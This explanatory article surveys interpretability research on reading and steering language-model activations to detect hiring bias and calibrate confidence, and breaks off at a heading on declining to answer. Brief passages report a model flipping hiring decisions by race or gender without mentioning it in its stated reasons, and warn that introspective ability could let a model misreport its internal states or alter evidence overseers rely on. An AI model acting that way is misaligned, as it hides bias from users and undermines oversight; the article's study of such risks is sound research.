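# Reading and editing a language model's internal states to detect bias and calibrate confidence

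## What is proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text and then produces answers one short piece of text at a time. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers, which whoever runs the model can record. Interpretability is the field that studies what those numbers represent and how they lead to the model's behaviour. Some researchers in the field hope to use the numbers to detect when a model treats people differently because of race or gender, and to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. They would also like to correct both kinds of fault by changing the numbers while the model runs.

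In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whether to interview job candidates and briefly justify each decision. They used real résumés and changed only the cues to race or gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model, invited Black and female candidates to interview 10 to 11% more often than white and male ones. On 63 résumés, the decision flipped when the demographic cue changed. The model wrote out its reasoning each time but did not mention race or gender in any of the 63 cases, so a recruiter who checked the justifications would have found nothing wrong. In models whose internal states they could access, the researchers found where race and gender were represented and neutralised those representations, which removed most of the difference.

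Suppose a clinician asks a model which of two drugs suits a patient, and the model says it is 90% confident in its answer. If answers of that kind are right only 70% of the time, the clinician will trust too many of them. This worry has some support. Maxime Griot and colleagues, in a *Nature Communications* study cited in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), concluded that language models lack the metacognition (roughly, knowledge of what one knows) that reliable medical reasoning needs. Much of the work on internal states uses other tasks, whose answers are easier to score. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that forecasts news events. When the model gave a forecast a 93% chance, it came true 70% of the time. The researchers also trained a small classifier on the model's internal numbers, and its estimates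 were much closer to the observed frequencies.

The researchers who propose such uses started from different concerns. *Internal experience machines*, a reading list that Robert Long published in 2026, traces the study of models' self-knowledge to work on confidence in 2022. In 2023 Ethan Perez and Long, who were concerned with whether AI systems might have morally significant states, proposed training models on questions about themselves that researchers can verify, to see whether the skill carries over to questions nobody can verify. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, connected self-knowledge to trust, because a person can decide how far to rely on a model for a given question if the model reports its confidence honestly. Binder and colleagues concede that the ability they demonstrate, which is a model's ability to predict simple properties of its own answers, has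 no practical application yet.

Plunkett and colleagues hope that better explanations of a model's decisions will help prevent bias and help users judge when to trust an output. Karvonen and Marks argue that nobody can write an instruction that works for every combination of employer, vacancy and applicant, whereas a model's internal representation of gender tends to stay much the same from one prompt to the next. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, point out that nobody marks the work of an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) as it goes, and suggest that an operator could use a confidence estimate from the agent's internal numbers to decide when to step in. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, hopes for models that accurately report their uncertainty and explain their motives, but adds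 that the same ability could help a model misreport or obscure its internal states.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers; the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied has 36. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the end of a résumé can depend on the name at the top. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the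 text and repeats the process.

An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. For an 800-token résumé, a 36-layer model computes 28,800 activations before it starts its answer. A single number in one of these lists rarely has an obvious meaning, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list.

The simplest such pattern is a direction, which is a vector in activation space along which some property appears to vary. The usual way to find one is to run the model on two groups of texts, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. If activations had only two entries, résumés with women's names might average (4, 1) and those with men's names (2, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length one gives the gender direction, (1, 0). A new résumé's position along this direction is the sum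 of the products of their matching entries. For a résumé with the activation (3.5, 7), that is 3.5 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 3.5, which is closer to the average for women's names (4) than to the average for men's names (2). In a real model the direction usually involves thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change what it does. If $v$ is the activation, $u$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength, the model continues its computation from $v + \alpha u$ instead of $v$. In the toy case, a strength of −1.5 moves the new résumé to (2, 7), the position typical of men's names, and changes nothing else about it. Researchers can also erase a résumé's position along the direction by setting it to zero. Affine concept editing, which Karvonen and Marks used, instead sets the position to a fixed neutral value, such as the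 midpoint, 3, in the toy case.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a label. The simplest probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is an activation, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher collects thousands of answers, records the activations for each, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits $w$ and $b$ to those labels without changing the language model.

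Probes have been popular since the mid-2010s, when researchers used them to show that a network's layers contain information such as syntactic categories and sentence length. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but warn that researchers must think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence. In the résumé case, if the name is in the text, a probe for gender will very likely succeed even if the model gives gender no weight in its decision.

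### Who reads a state, and who edits it

A readout is any statement about a model's internal state, and there are three ways to get one. An outside probe needs the least computation because it uses numbers the model already computes. It can answer only the question that researchers chose when they labeled its training data. A probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct, for example, can't tell us that an applicant's college swayed a decision.

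A trained translator turns an activation into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from those words alone. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation resembles the original. The method's advantage over a probe is that its descriptions can mention things nobody thought to look for. But the descriptions can also be false. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Rereading the text easily exposes that kind of mistake but not a false statement about the model's reasoning, so Anthropic tries to corroborate what the descriptions suggest by independent methods.

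Finally, researchers can ask the model about its internal states. Plunkett and colleagues present "just asking" as a third approach to understanding models, alongside behavioural experiments and the study of their internals. It needs no access to activations, and a chatbot that gives its confidence as a percentage is making this kind of report. But models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so they can confabulate, meaning they can produce a fluent account of an internal state that played no part in producing the account. Researchers would like to find privileged access instead, which is knowledge that a model has of its own states and that an outsider could not get from the input alone.

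Plunkett and colleagues point out that accurate confidence does not establish privileged access. A model might assign low confidence to a question about a rare disease simply because such questions are hard for everybody. Lindsey avoids this problem with a procedure called concept injection, planting a known concept in a model's activations and then asking whether the model notices anything. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of such experiments and found that the results were "fairly messy" and that other factors could explain much of what looks like access.

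These methods can overlap. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models that learned, through extra training, to explain what goes on inside a model. When such a model explains itself, it is both a trained translator and the source of a self-report. These self-explanations were more accurate than explanations by another model, even a more capable one.

People use "self-inspection" and "introspection" loosely for all of these ways of reading, which blurs the differences further. Mammen and colleagues use "passive introspection" for fitting an outside classifier to an agent's residual stream, although the agent contributes nothing to the reading. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* proposes the name "introspective interpretability" for trained explanation. Plunkett and colleagues call their questions to the model introspection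 prompts but say they are agnostic about whether the model introspects. Long sees no consensus on what "introspection" should mean for AI, and Ben Brubaker, in Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), notes that philosophers and psychologists still argue over what it is in people. When someone claims that a model "inspected itself", it is therefore useful to ask what produced the readout.

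A researcher usually edits a model with a few lines of code that alter the activations at chosen layers. This requires either the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that define it, or the cooperation of the company that holds them. Karvonen and Marks could edit four openly available models, but could only compare answers from GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most employers and hospitals that rent a model from a supplier are also limited to comparing answers.

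The model itself could also do the editing. Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as aquariums, and found that their activations aligned more with the vector for that word than when they were told not to think about it. This shows that an instruction can shift a model's internal states without changing the text it writes, but it does not show that a model can find and remove its own bias. A model able to change its activations might also change the evidence that an overseer relies on, a problem that does not arise when a researcher does the editing.

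### Measuring confidence

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Suppose the clinician's model answers 100 questions, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and gets 70 right. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Real models state many different confidences, so researchers sort the answers into bins, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compare confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

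$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is their average stated confidence. In the example, all 100 answers fall in one bin, and the ECE is 0.20.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the 70 right and 30 wrong answers average 0.25. If the confidence had been 70% for every answer, the ECE would have been zero and the Brier score 0.21. The Brier score would have stayed well above zero because giving every answer the same confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

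AUROC measures that separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If the model had stated 99% on each of its 70 right answers and 91% on each of its 30 wrong ones, its AUROC would be 1.0, even though it stated over 90% confidence on every answer and was right only 70% of the time.

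| Stated confidence on the same 100 answers, 70 of them right | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 99% on right answers, 91% on wrong ones | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The last row has the worst calibration error but by far the most useful scores. Anyone who learned from earlier answers that a score of 91% means the answer is wrong could relabel the scores and separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Relabelling can't help with the first row, where the best correction is to write 70% everywhere. Which measure matters depends on the use. A hospital that wants a doctor to review the least reliable tenth of a model's answers needs good ranking. If it tells patients a probability, or acts on any answer above 95%, it needs calibration as well.

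An internal readout can improve calibration without improving ranking. In the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, the probe and the model's stated confidence were about equally good at telling good forecasts from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. A correction table for the stated confidences might in principle improve calibration too.

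### Measuring bias, and why it is harder to check

Outcome bias is a difference in decisions between cases that differ only in a protected attribute such as race or gender. Researchers measure it with matched pairs. They make two versions of a résumé that differ only in the name or another cue, run the model on both, and compare how often each version gets an interview. The method comes from audits of human employers. The best known is "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan.

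Suppose a model screens 200 résumés, each in two versions with different names, and invites 90 applicants to interview under one set of names and 78 under the other. The outcome bias is 6 percentage points. That average can hide flips in opposite directions. If 16 applicants were invited only under the first set of names and 4 only under the second, the name changed the outcome for 20 applicants, although the totals differ by only 12.

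Checking a model's confidence requires very different evidence from checking it for bias. Researchers can score answers to medical questions immediately if the correct answers are known, and they can score forecasts once the event happens or fails to. One outcome provides little evidence about whether 90% was the right confidence, but a few hundred provide a good deal. Researchers can also use the scored answers to train a probe, then test it on new questions scored the same way. For bias, a rejected applicant's file doesn't show whether the name changed the decision, and neither does anything that happens to the applicant later. The only way to find out is to construct a counterfactual, which means asking what the model would have done had the name been different.

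This comparison is easier to make with a model than with a human recruiter, because a model with no memory of the first run can read the same résumé again as if for the first time. But the result depends on what the researcher changes. Karvonen and Marks signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network instead of a name, and acknowledged that a college may also signal prestige, region and academic focus, so a changed decision need not have come from race alone. If a model picks its words partly at random, the same résumé can also get different answers on two runs, so a single changed decision is weak evidence until the researcher has repeated both versions.

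Detecting bias from activations still requires a counterfactual. A readout can correctly show that the model represents an applicant as a woman without showing whether that affected the decision. To test this, a researcher can change the activation instead of the résumé, moving it along the gender direction and checking whether the decision changes. The test depends on how well that direction isolates gender, and Lindsey cautions that a vector extracted for one concept may carry other meanings for the model. If the supposed gender direction also encodes something about occupation or seniority, the decision may have changed for that reason.

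## Estimating confidence from hidden states with probes

A correctness probe is trained to predict whether a model's answer is right. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic built one for the company's models in 2022, and a 2024 system called InternalInspector read internal states from all layers at once. Most recent work uses simpler probes on openly available models. On questions like those in its training set, such a probe usually predicts correctness better than the confidence the model states in words. It is less clear what the probe detects and how far that applies to other questions.

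### Building a correctness probe

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, follows a typical recipe with five open models and questions on factual recall, logic and mathematics:

1. Give the model a question and record its activation at the last token, before it starts to answer. Kale did this at every eighth layer.
2. Let the model answer. Label the answer 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.
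3. Divide the questions. Out of 1,800, Kale kept 720 for the final test and used 1,080 for training.
4. Fit one logistic regression per layer, leaving out a tenth of the training questions.
5. Use that tenth to pick the layer with the lowest calibration error, then run its probe on the 720 test questions.

For question $i$, with activation $h_i$ and label $z_i$, the probe's estimate is $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Fitting means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

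$$-\sum_i \bigl[z_i \log p_i + (1 - z_i)\log(1 - p_i)\bigr]$$

apart from a small penalty that discourages large weights. If $w \cdot h_i + b$ comes to 2, the estimate is 0.88. A right answer then adds 0.13 to the sum and a wrong one adds 2.13, so the fit moves away from weights that give wrong answers high estimates.

Kale first compressed each activation to 128 numbers, keeping the directions along which the activations varied most, so the probe had only 129 parameters to learn from 972 questions. An uncompressed activation from a model with 8 billion parameters has about 4,000 entries, so a probe trained on it would have more weights than examples and could match the training labels by coincidence. Testing the probe on held-out questions would reveal this, because the coincidences don't repeat there.

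Larger probes seem to do worse than linear ones when labels are scarce and no better when there are more. With 600 training examples, Kale's logistic regression had an ECE of 0.156 on factual questions, compared with 0.354 for a small neural network with one hidden layer and 0.401 for one with two. The larger probes also did worse on logic and mathematics, which Kale attributes to overfitting. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several thousand training questions for some datasets and found that two-layer probes performed no differently from linear ones. These results would make sense if most of the information about correctness that a probe can read lies along a single direction.

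Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, skipped the fitting altogether. They took as their direction the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive score puts a question on the side of the right answers. AUROC can measure how well the score ranks questions, but its calibration is undefined until someone converts it to a probability. The method found a usable direction with only 160 labelled questions, and did as well with 2,560 as with the full 48,540.

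A probe can also read the activation after the model has answered. In Kale's experiments, this lowered the ECE on factual questions from 0.161 to 0.104 and raised the AUROC from 0.696 to 0.756. But the model has to write the whole answer first, which more than doubles the compute needed for the estimate. To avoid this, Kale used the after-answer probe to give each training question a graded score, such as 0.7, and trained a linear regression to predict that score from the before-answer activation. On factual questions, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.731, which closed more than half the gap between the two probes. Graded targets probably help because the after-answer probe can score a lucky guess and a solid answer differently, whereas both would otherwise get the label 1.

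Yang and colleagues took their graded labels from the model's behaviour. Because an answer can change from run to run, they ran each question 100 times and used the share of right answers, $\mu_i$, as the label. They call agreement with this share capability calibration, as opposed to response calibration, which compares confidence with a single answer. The two Brier scores differ by an amount that depends only on the model:

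$$\text{Brier}_{\text{capability}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Brier}_{\text{response}}\bigr] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i(1 - \mu_i)$$

If a model answers a question correctly 70 times in 100, a probe that outputs 0.7 for that question gets a perfect capability score of zero. Scored against single answers, the same output averages 0.21. This error comes from randomness in how the model samples words, so no estimate made before the answer could remove it. Probes trained on ten runs per question were nearly as good as those trained on 100.

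The probes in this study require less computation than generating one extra token, and for two of the three models they were generally the best method tested. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, its stated confidence had a capability Brier score of 0.120, where lower is better, and its probe scored 0.103. Correcting the stated confidence with isotonic regression, which learns to adjust the values without reversing their order, lowered its score to 0.081. With the same correction, Olmo-3-7B's stated confidence scored 0.184, much worse than its probe's 0.110. Whether a probe is worthwhile therefore depends on the model, and corrected stated confidence is a fairer comparison than the raw percentages.

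### Moving a probe to other questions

A hospital may want a probe for its own questions but have labels only for other questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found each model's direction on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to questions about people's birth years, which country a city is in, Olympic gold medals, and simple sums, and to GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

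They compared the direction with the model's stated confidence and with a baseline that uses only the question text. For the baseline, a separate OpenAI model turned each question into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, and a logistic regression learned to predict from those numbers which questions the tested model would get right. The baseline doesn't use the tested model's activations, so it can learn only which kinds of question that model tends to get wrong.

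| Test questions | Direction from TriviaQA | Text-only baseline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held out) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

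*AUROC, lowest and highest of six models.*

On new TriviaQA questions, the text-only baseline beat the direction for five of the six models, so someone who needed confidence estimates only for trivia could do without the activations. The direction did better on the other factual sets, where it kept most of its accuracy and the baseline lost much of its own. The baseline had presumably learned which trivia topics the model was bad at, which helps little on other kinds of data, such as a list of towns.

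The direction performed close to chance on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently, but a direction learned from trivia ranked simple sums well, which complicates that explanation. The difficulty seems to come from problems that take several steps, or from the word-problem format. A direction trained on GSM8K itself predicted success reasonably well, so the information is present before the answer, but in a different direction. Directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, and the researchers suspect that some of them capture cues specific to one dataset.

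AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it can't show whether a transferred probe gives usable probabilities. Yang and colleagues tested this with the Brier score, training a probe on each of seven datasets and testing each probe on all seven. SimpleQA is a set of very hard factual questions, and MATH contains competition problems. Some of the results for Olmo-3-7B follow.

| Probe trained on | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | GSM8K | MATH |
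|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.138 | 0.155 |
| SimpleQA | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.534 | 0.451 |
| GSM8K | 0.292 | 0.604 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| MATH | 0.263 | 0.481 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Random numbers from 0 to 1 | 0.275 | 0.313 | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| *Share the model gets right* | *49%* | *2%* | *93%* | *90%* |

*Capability Brier score on each test set; lower is better.*

The two mathematics probes are nearly interchangeable. Results across domains are much worse, and a probe trained on GSM8K does worse on SimpleQA than random numbers would. Yang and colleagues conclude that probes transfer reasonably well within a domain but not consistently between domains. Judging by the bottom row, part of the reason may be that a probe trained where the model is right 93% of the time learns to give high estimates, and almost every high estimate is wrong on SimpleQA. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe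 trained on SimpleQA scored 0.85 on GSM8K, about what it would have scored by always estimating 4%, roughly the model's success rate on SimpleQA.

A difference in difficulty can also prevent transfer within a domain. SimpleQA and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, yet the SimpleQA probe did worse than random numbers on TriviaQA. The good transfer between GSM8K and MATH may be partly due to their similar success rates. An operator can correct this kind of error by using a few dozen scored answers from the new setting to shift the estimates up or down. This would not fix the near-random ranking on GSM8K that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found. Training on TriviaQA and GSM8K together gave Olmo-3-7B a probe that worked on both (0.115 and 0.037), but the combined training did not reliably help on general exams.

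Kale reports the same limit. The distilled predictors transferred to new datasets within the same domain (factual recall, logic or mathematics), most easily within factual recall. Kale found no stable benefit over an ordinary before-answer probe when the predictors were transferred between domains.

### Tracking accuracy or tracking consistency

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what carries over when a probe does transfer by training ten open models to predict their own accuracy. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options, without writing out any reasoning. This format let the researchers compute accuracy exactly, as the probability the model gives to the correct option.

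Unlike in the designs above, they trained a small set of additional weights inside the language model, together with a linear probe on its last layer. The altered model could no longer answer questions, so it had to predict the original model's accuracy. The results therefore show what a model can learn to estimate about itself, which may be more than a probe can read from an unaltered model.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Estimates improved for every model and dataset, even though the test questions covered topics absent from training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

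The 0.04 baseline was measured under harsh conditions. The models received the request as raw text, without the chat formatting that many of them were trained to use, and had to state a percentage within five tokens. The comparison also changes two things at once, since one number comes from words and the other from a probe. Yax and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the improvement as a starting point. They are mainly interested in what the trained estimates follow.

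They compared the estimates with two quantities. One was accuracy. The other was output consistency, which measures how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on one option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$. The consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly, which maximizes the entropy $H$, and 1 when it puts all the probability on one option.

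The two quantities differ when a model reliably chooses a wrong answer. For example, a clinician might ask which of four drugs to use, where the correct answer is drug B. The model favours drug A because it learned an outdated guideline from its training text.

| Case | A | B (correct) | C | D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
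| The model is guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| The model follows the old guideline | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

In the third case the entropy is $-(0.94 \ln 0.94 + 3 \times 0.02 \ln 0.02) = 0.293$. Dividing by $\ln 4 = 1.386$ gives 0.21, so the consistency is 0.79, the same as in the first case, where the model assigns most of its probability to the correct answer. If a probe has learned to give 90% confidence at that level of consistency, the clinician sees 90% in both cases. That figure is nearly right in the first case but overstates the model's accuracy by 88 percentage points in the third.

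Yax and colleagues found this pattern in their medical and science questions. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence on medical questions formed a U-shape when plotted against accuracy. Confidence was high where accuracy was high, lower in the middle, and high again for many questions the model almost never got right. It never fell below 25%, the success rate of guessing among four options, although the model did worse than that on many questions. The same estimates formed nearly a straight line when plotted against output consistency, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy.

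Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), probably because the arithmetic test was much closer to the training data. The researchers had held out multiplication by a one-digit number, but the training questions included harder multiplication and easy addition. To check this explanation, they tested every trained model on all five datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medicine and science. When they were trained on medicine or science, it tracked consistency on all five datasets.

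They then measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from the training data, using a separate model to compare meanings. Confidence was closer to accuracy on questions near the training data and moved towards consistency as the distance grew. The order of learning on medicine and science fits this pattern. The models picked up consistency early in training and later learned how accurate they were on individual training questions, which did not extend to the test topics.

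The last layer directly determines the output probabilities, so a probe there might simply recompute consistency. To test this, Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. Confidence still followed consistency on medicine and science, but it lost most of its advantage for accuracy on arithmetic. Information about consistency is therefore available well before the model produces its output.

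They describe confidence that tracks consistency as first-person metacognition, since it depends on how concentrated the model's own beliefs are. Confidence that tracks accuracy is more like third-person metacognition, because an outsider who had watched the model answer many sums could also judge how good it is at sums. On this account, a firmly held false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one, so training on confidence may not teach the model to detect such errors in unfamiliar topics.

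Repeated sampling has the same limit. Yang and colleagues also estimated confidence by asking a model the same question several times and counting how many answers agreed with the most common one. More samples usually helped, but for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, the Brier score worsened from 0.127 with 5 samples to 0.141 with 20. If the most common answer is wrong, further samples only raise the estimated confidence in it. Similarly, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that one of the wrong answers scoring highest on their correctness direction gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

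Consistency is still worth measuring because it separates guesses from settled answers in any subject, and many mistakes are guesses. But on a multiple-choice test, the operator can calculate it from the output probabilities without a probe. A probe is more useful for free-text answers, where measuring consistency directly would take many runs. To catch mistakes the model makes consistently, the operator needs scored questions similar to those the model will face.

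### Long reasoning and a baseline that reads the text

Many current models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning provides far more material both for probes and for anyone reading the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared probing with reading the text on hard mathematics problems, using versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

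Their probe was a small neural network that read activations from two layers at successive steps of the reasoning and estimated whether the final answer would be right. The baseline was a classifier that used eleven features of the text and no activations. The features included how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number of sentences. Before evaluating the probes, the researchers decided that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than that of the best such baseline.

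The probe reached 0.81 for both models. The text baseline reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, so the gain was real but below the margin. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the baseline, which means the activations held some information that was not in those features. A logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse than the more flexible classifier, so using it as the only baseline would have overstated the probe's advantage.

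Subhnil and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by how the reasoning had failed. They stopped each piece of reasoning at many points and let the model continue from each point, usually 8 or 16 times. They called a failure a capability gap if almost no continuation succeeded even from the start, and a near miss if some continuations succeeded at every point. In a third group, the model could have succeeded until one wrong step, such as a sign error, after which it almost never recovered.

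A wrong answer counted as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. For the larger model, the probe missed 47% of near misses and 81% of failures caused by a single step. It missed about as large a share of capability gaps, which made up more than half of all wrong answers. The difference between near misses and single-step failures remained after the researchers controlled for problem difficulty, length, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success. In the smaller model, the remaining difference was too small to meet the threshold they had set.

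A well-calibrated probe can still miss wrong answers. If a probe assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 80 are right, it is perfectly calibrated on them, but a 50% cutoff misses all 20 errors. Subhnil and colleagues found that their probe was well calibrated overall, partly because most answers were right.

The pattern resembles what Yax and colleagues saw. The probe does better on failures that another attempt might avoid than on failures the model would probably repeat. The match is loose, because a model can fail every attempt with a different wrong answer, and Subhnil and colleagues did not measure whether the wrong answers agreed.

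Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step at which the reasoning became unrecoverable. This step tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model, so a simple baseline is to predict a late step from the length alone. A probe trained to find the step failed to beat this baseline in any of ten runs. Averaging the predictions of several probes did beat it in one of two versions, so the activations may contain useful information that a single probe is too noisy to recover. The labels are also noisy because each is based on a handful of continuations, and the researchers think this noise is the main obstacle.

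### What a correlation can establish

Correctness probes are correlational. Researchers record a model's activations and whether its answers were correct, then look for a relationship between the two. A probe that works on held-out questions shows that activations at a certain layer and point in the text contain information that predicts correctness on questions of that kind. This is enough for uses that need only a good ranking, such as choosing which answers a doctor should review, because those uses don't depend on why the score works.

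The correlation does not show what the information is about. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that activations contain a signal of the model's own competence missing from the question's surface meaning. Their transfer results are good evidence that a general-purpose text embedding misses something, but that could be how obscure a town is, which would make the question hard for any model. A sharper test would be to train a probe on one model's activations to predict another model's mistakes. If it did as well as a probe trained on the second model's own activations, the signal would mostly be about the question.

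A probe's output also depends on its training labels and design. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same activations, with labels based on how often continuations of the wrong attempts succeeded. The original probe tended to score single-step failures higher than near misses (AUROC 0.76), while the second tended to score them lower (AUROC 0.40). The probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. Either way, neither ranking can be taken to show how the model itself represents its reasoning failures.

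Knowing how likely a model is to be wrong is also not enough to correct its errors. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a probe to decide when a model should stop in the middle of a mathematics problem and ask a question, usually of a second copy of itself. The probe was reasonably calibrated, with Brier scores between 0.121 and 0.157, but the interruptions were as likely to spoil correct reasoning as to rescue wrong reasoning. An operator who used the probe only to send doubtful answers to a person would avoid that problem.

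The correlation also doesn't show whether the model uses the information when it answers or states its confidence. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too.

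## Tests of whether models use and report their internal confidence

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model does not use. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its study of where verbal confidence, the confidence a model states in words or numbers, comes from. At one token in the prompt, a probe could read much of the confidence that the model was about to state, but altering the activations at that token hardly changed the stated confidence.

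Steering can show whether a model uses a signal. If adding a supposed confidence direction makes a model answer questions it would otherwise have declined, its behaviour depends on something that varies along that direction, though that may not be confidence.

Activation patching needs three runs. In the first, the researcher gives the model a normal prompt and saves its activations. In the second, the researcher scrambles part of the prompt so that the behaviour of interest disappears. The third run repeats the second, but the researcher restores one activation saved from the first, at one layer and one token. If the behaviour returns, that activation holds enough information to produce it.

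Ablation tests whether the model needs an activation to produce a behaviour. The researcher runs the model normally but replaces the activation with its average over many prompts, which removes the information specific to the current prompt. If the behaviour fails, the model needed that information. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because another token may hold a copy.

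### Declining to answer

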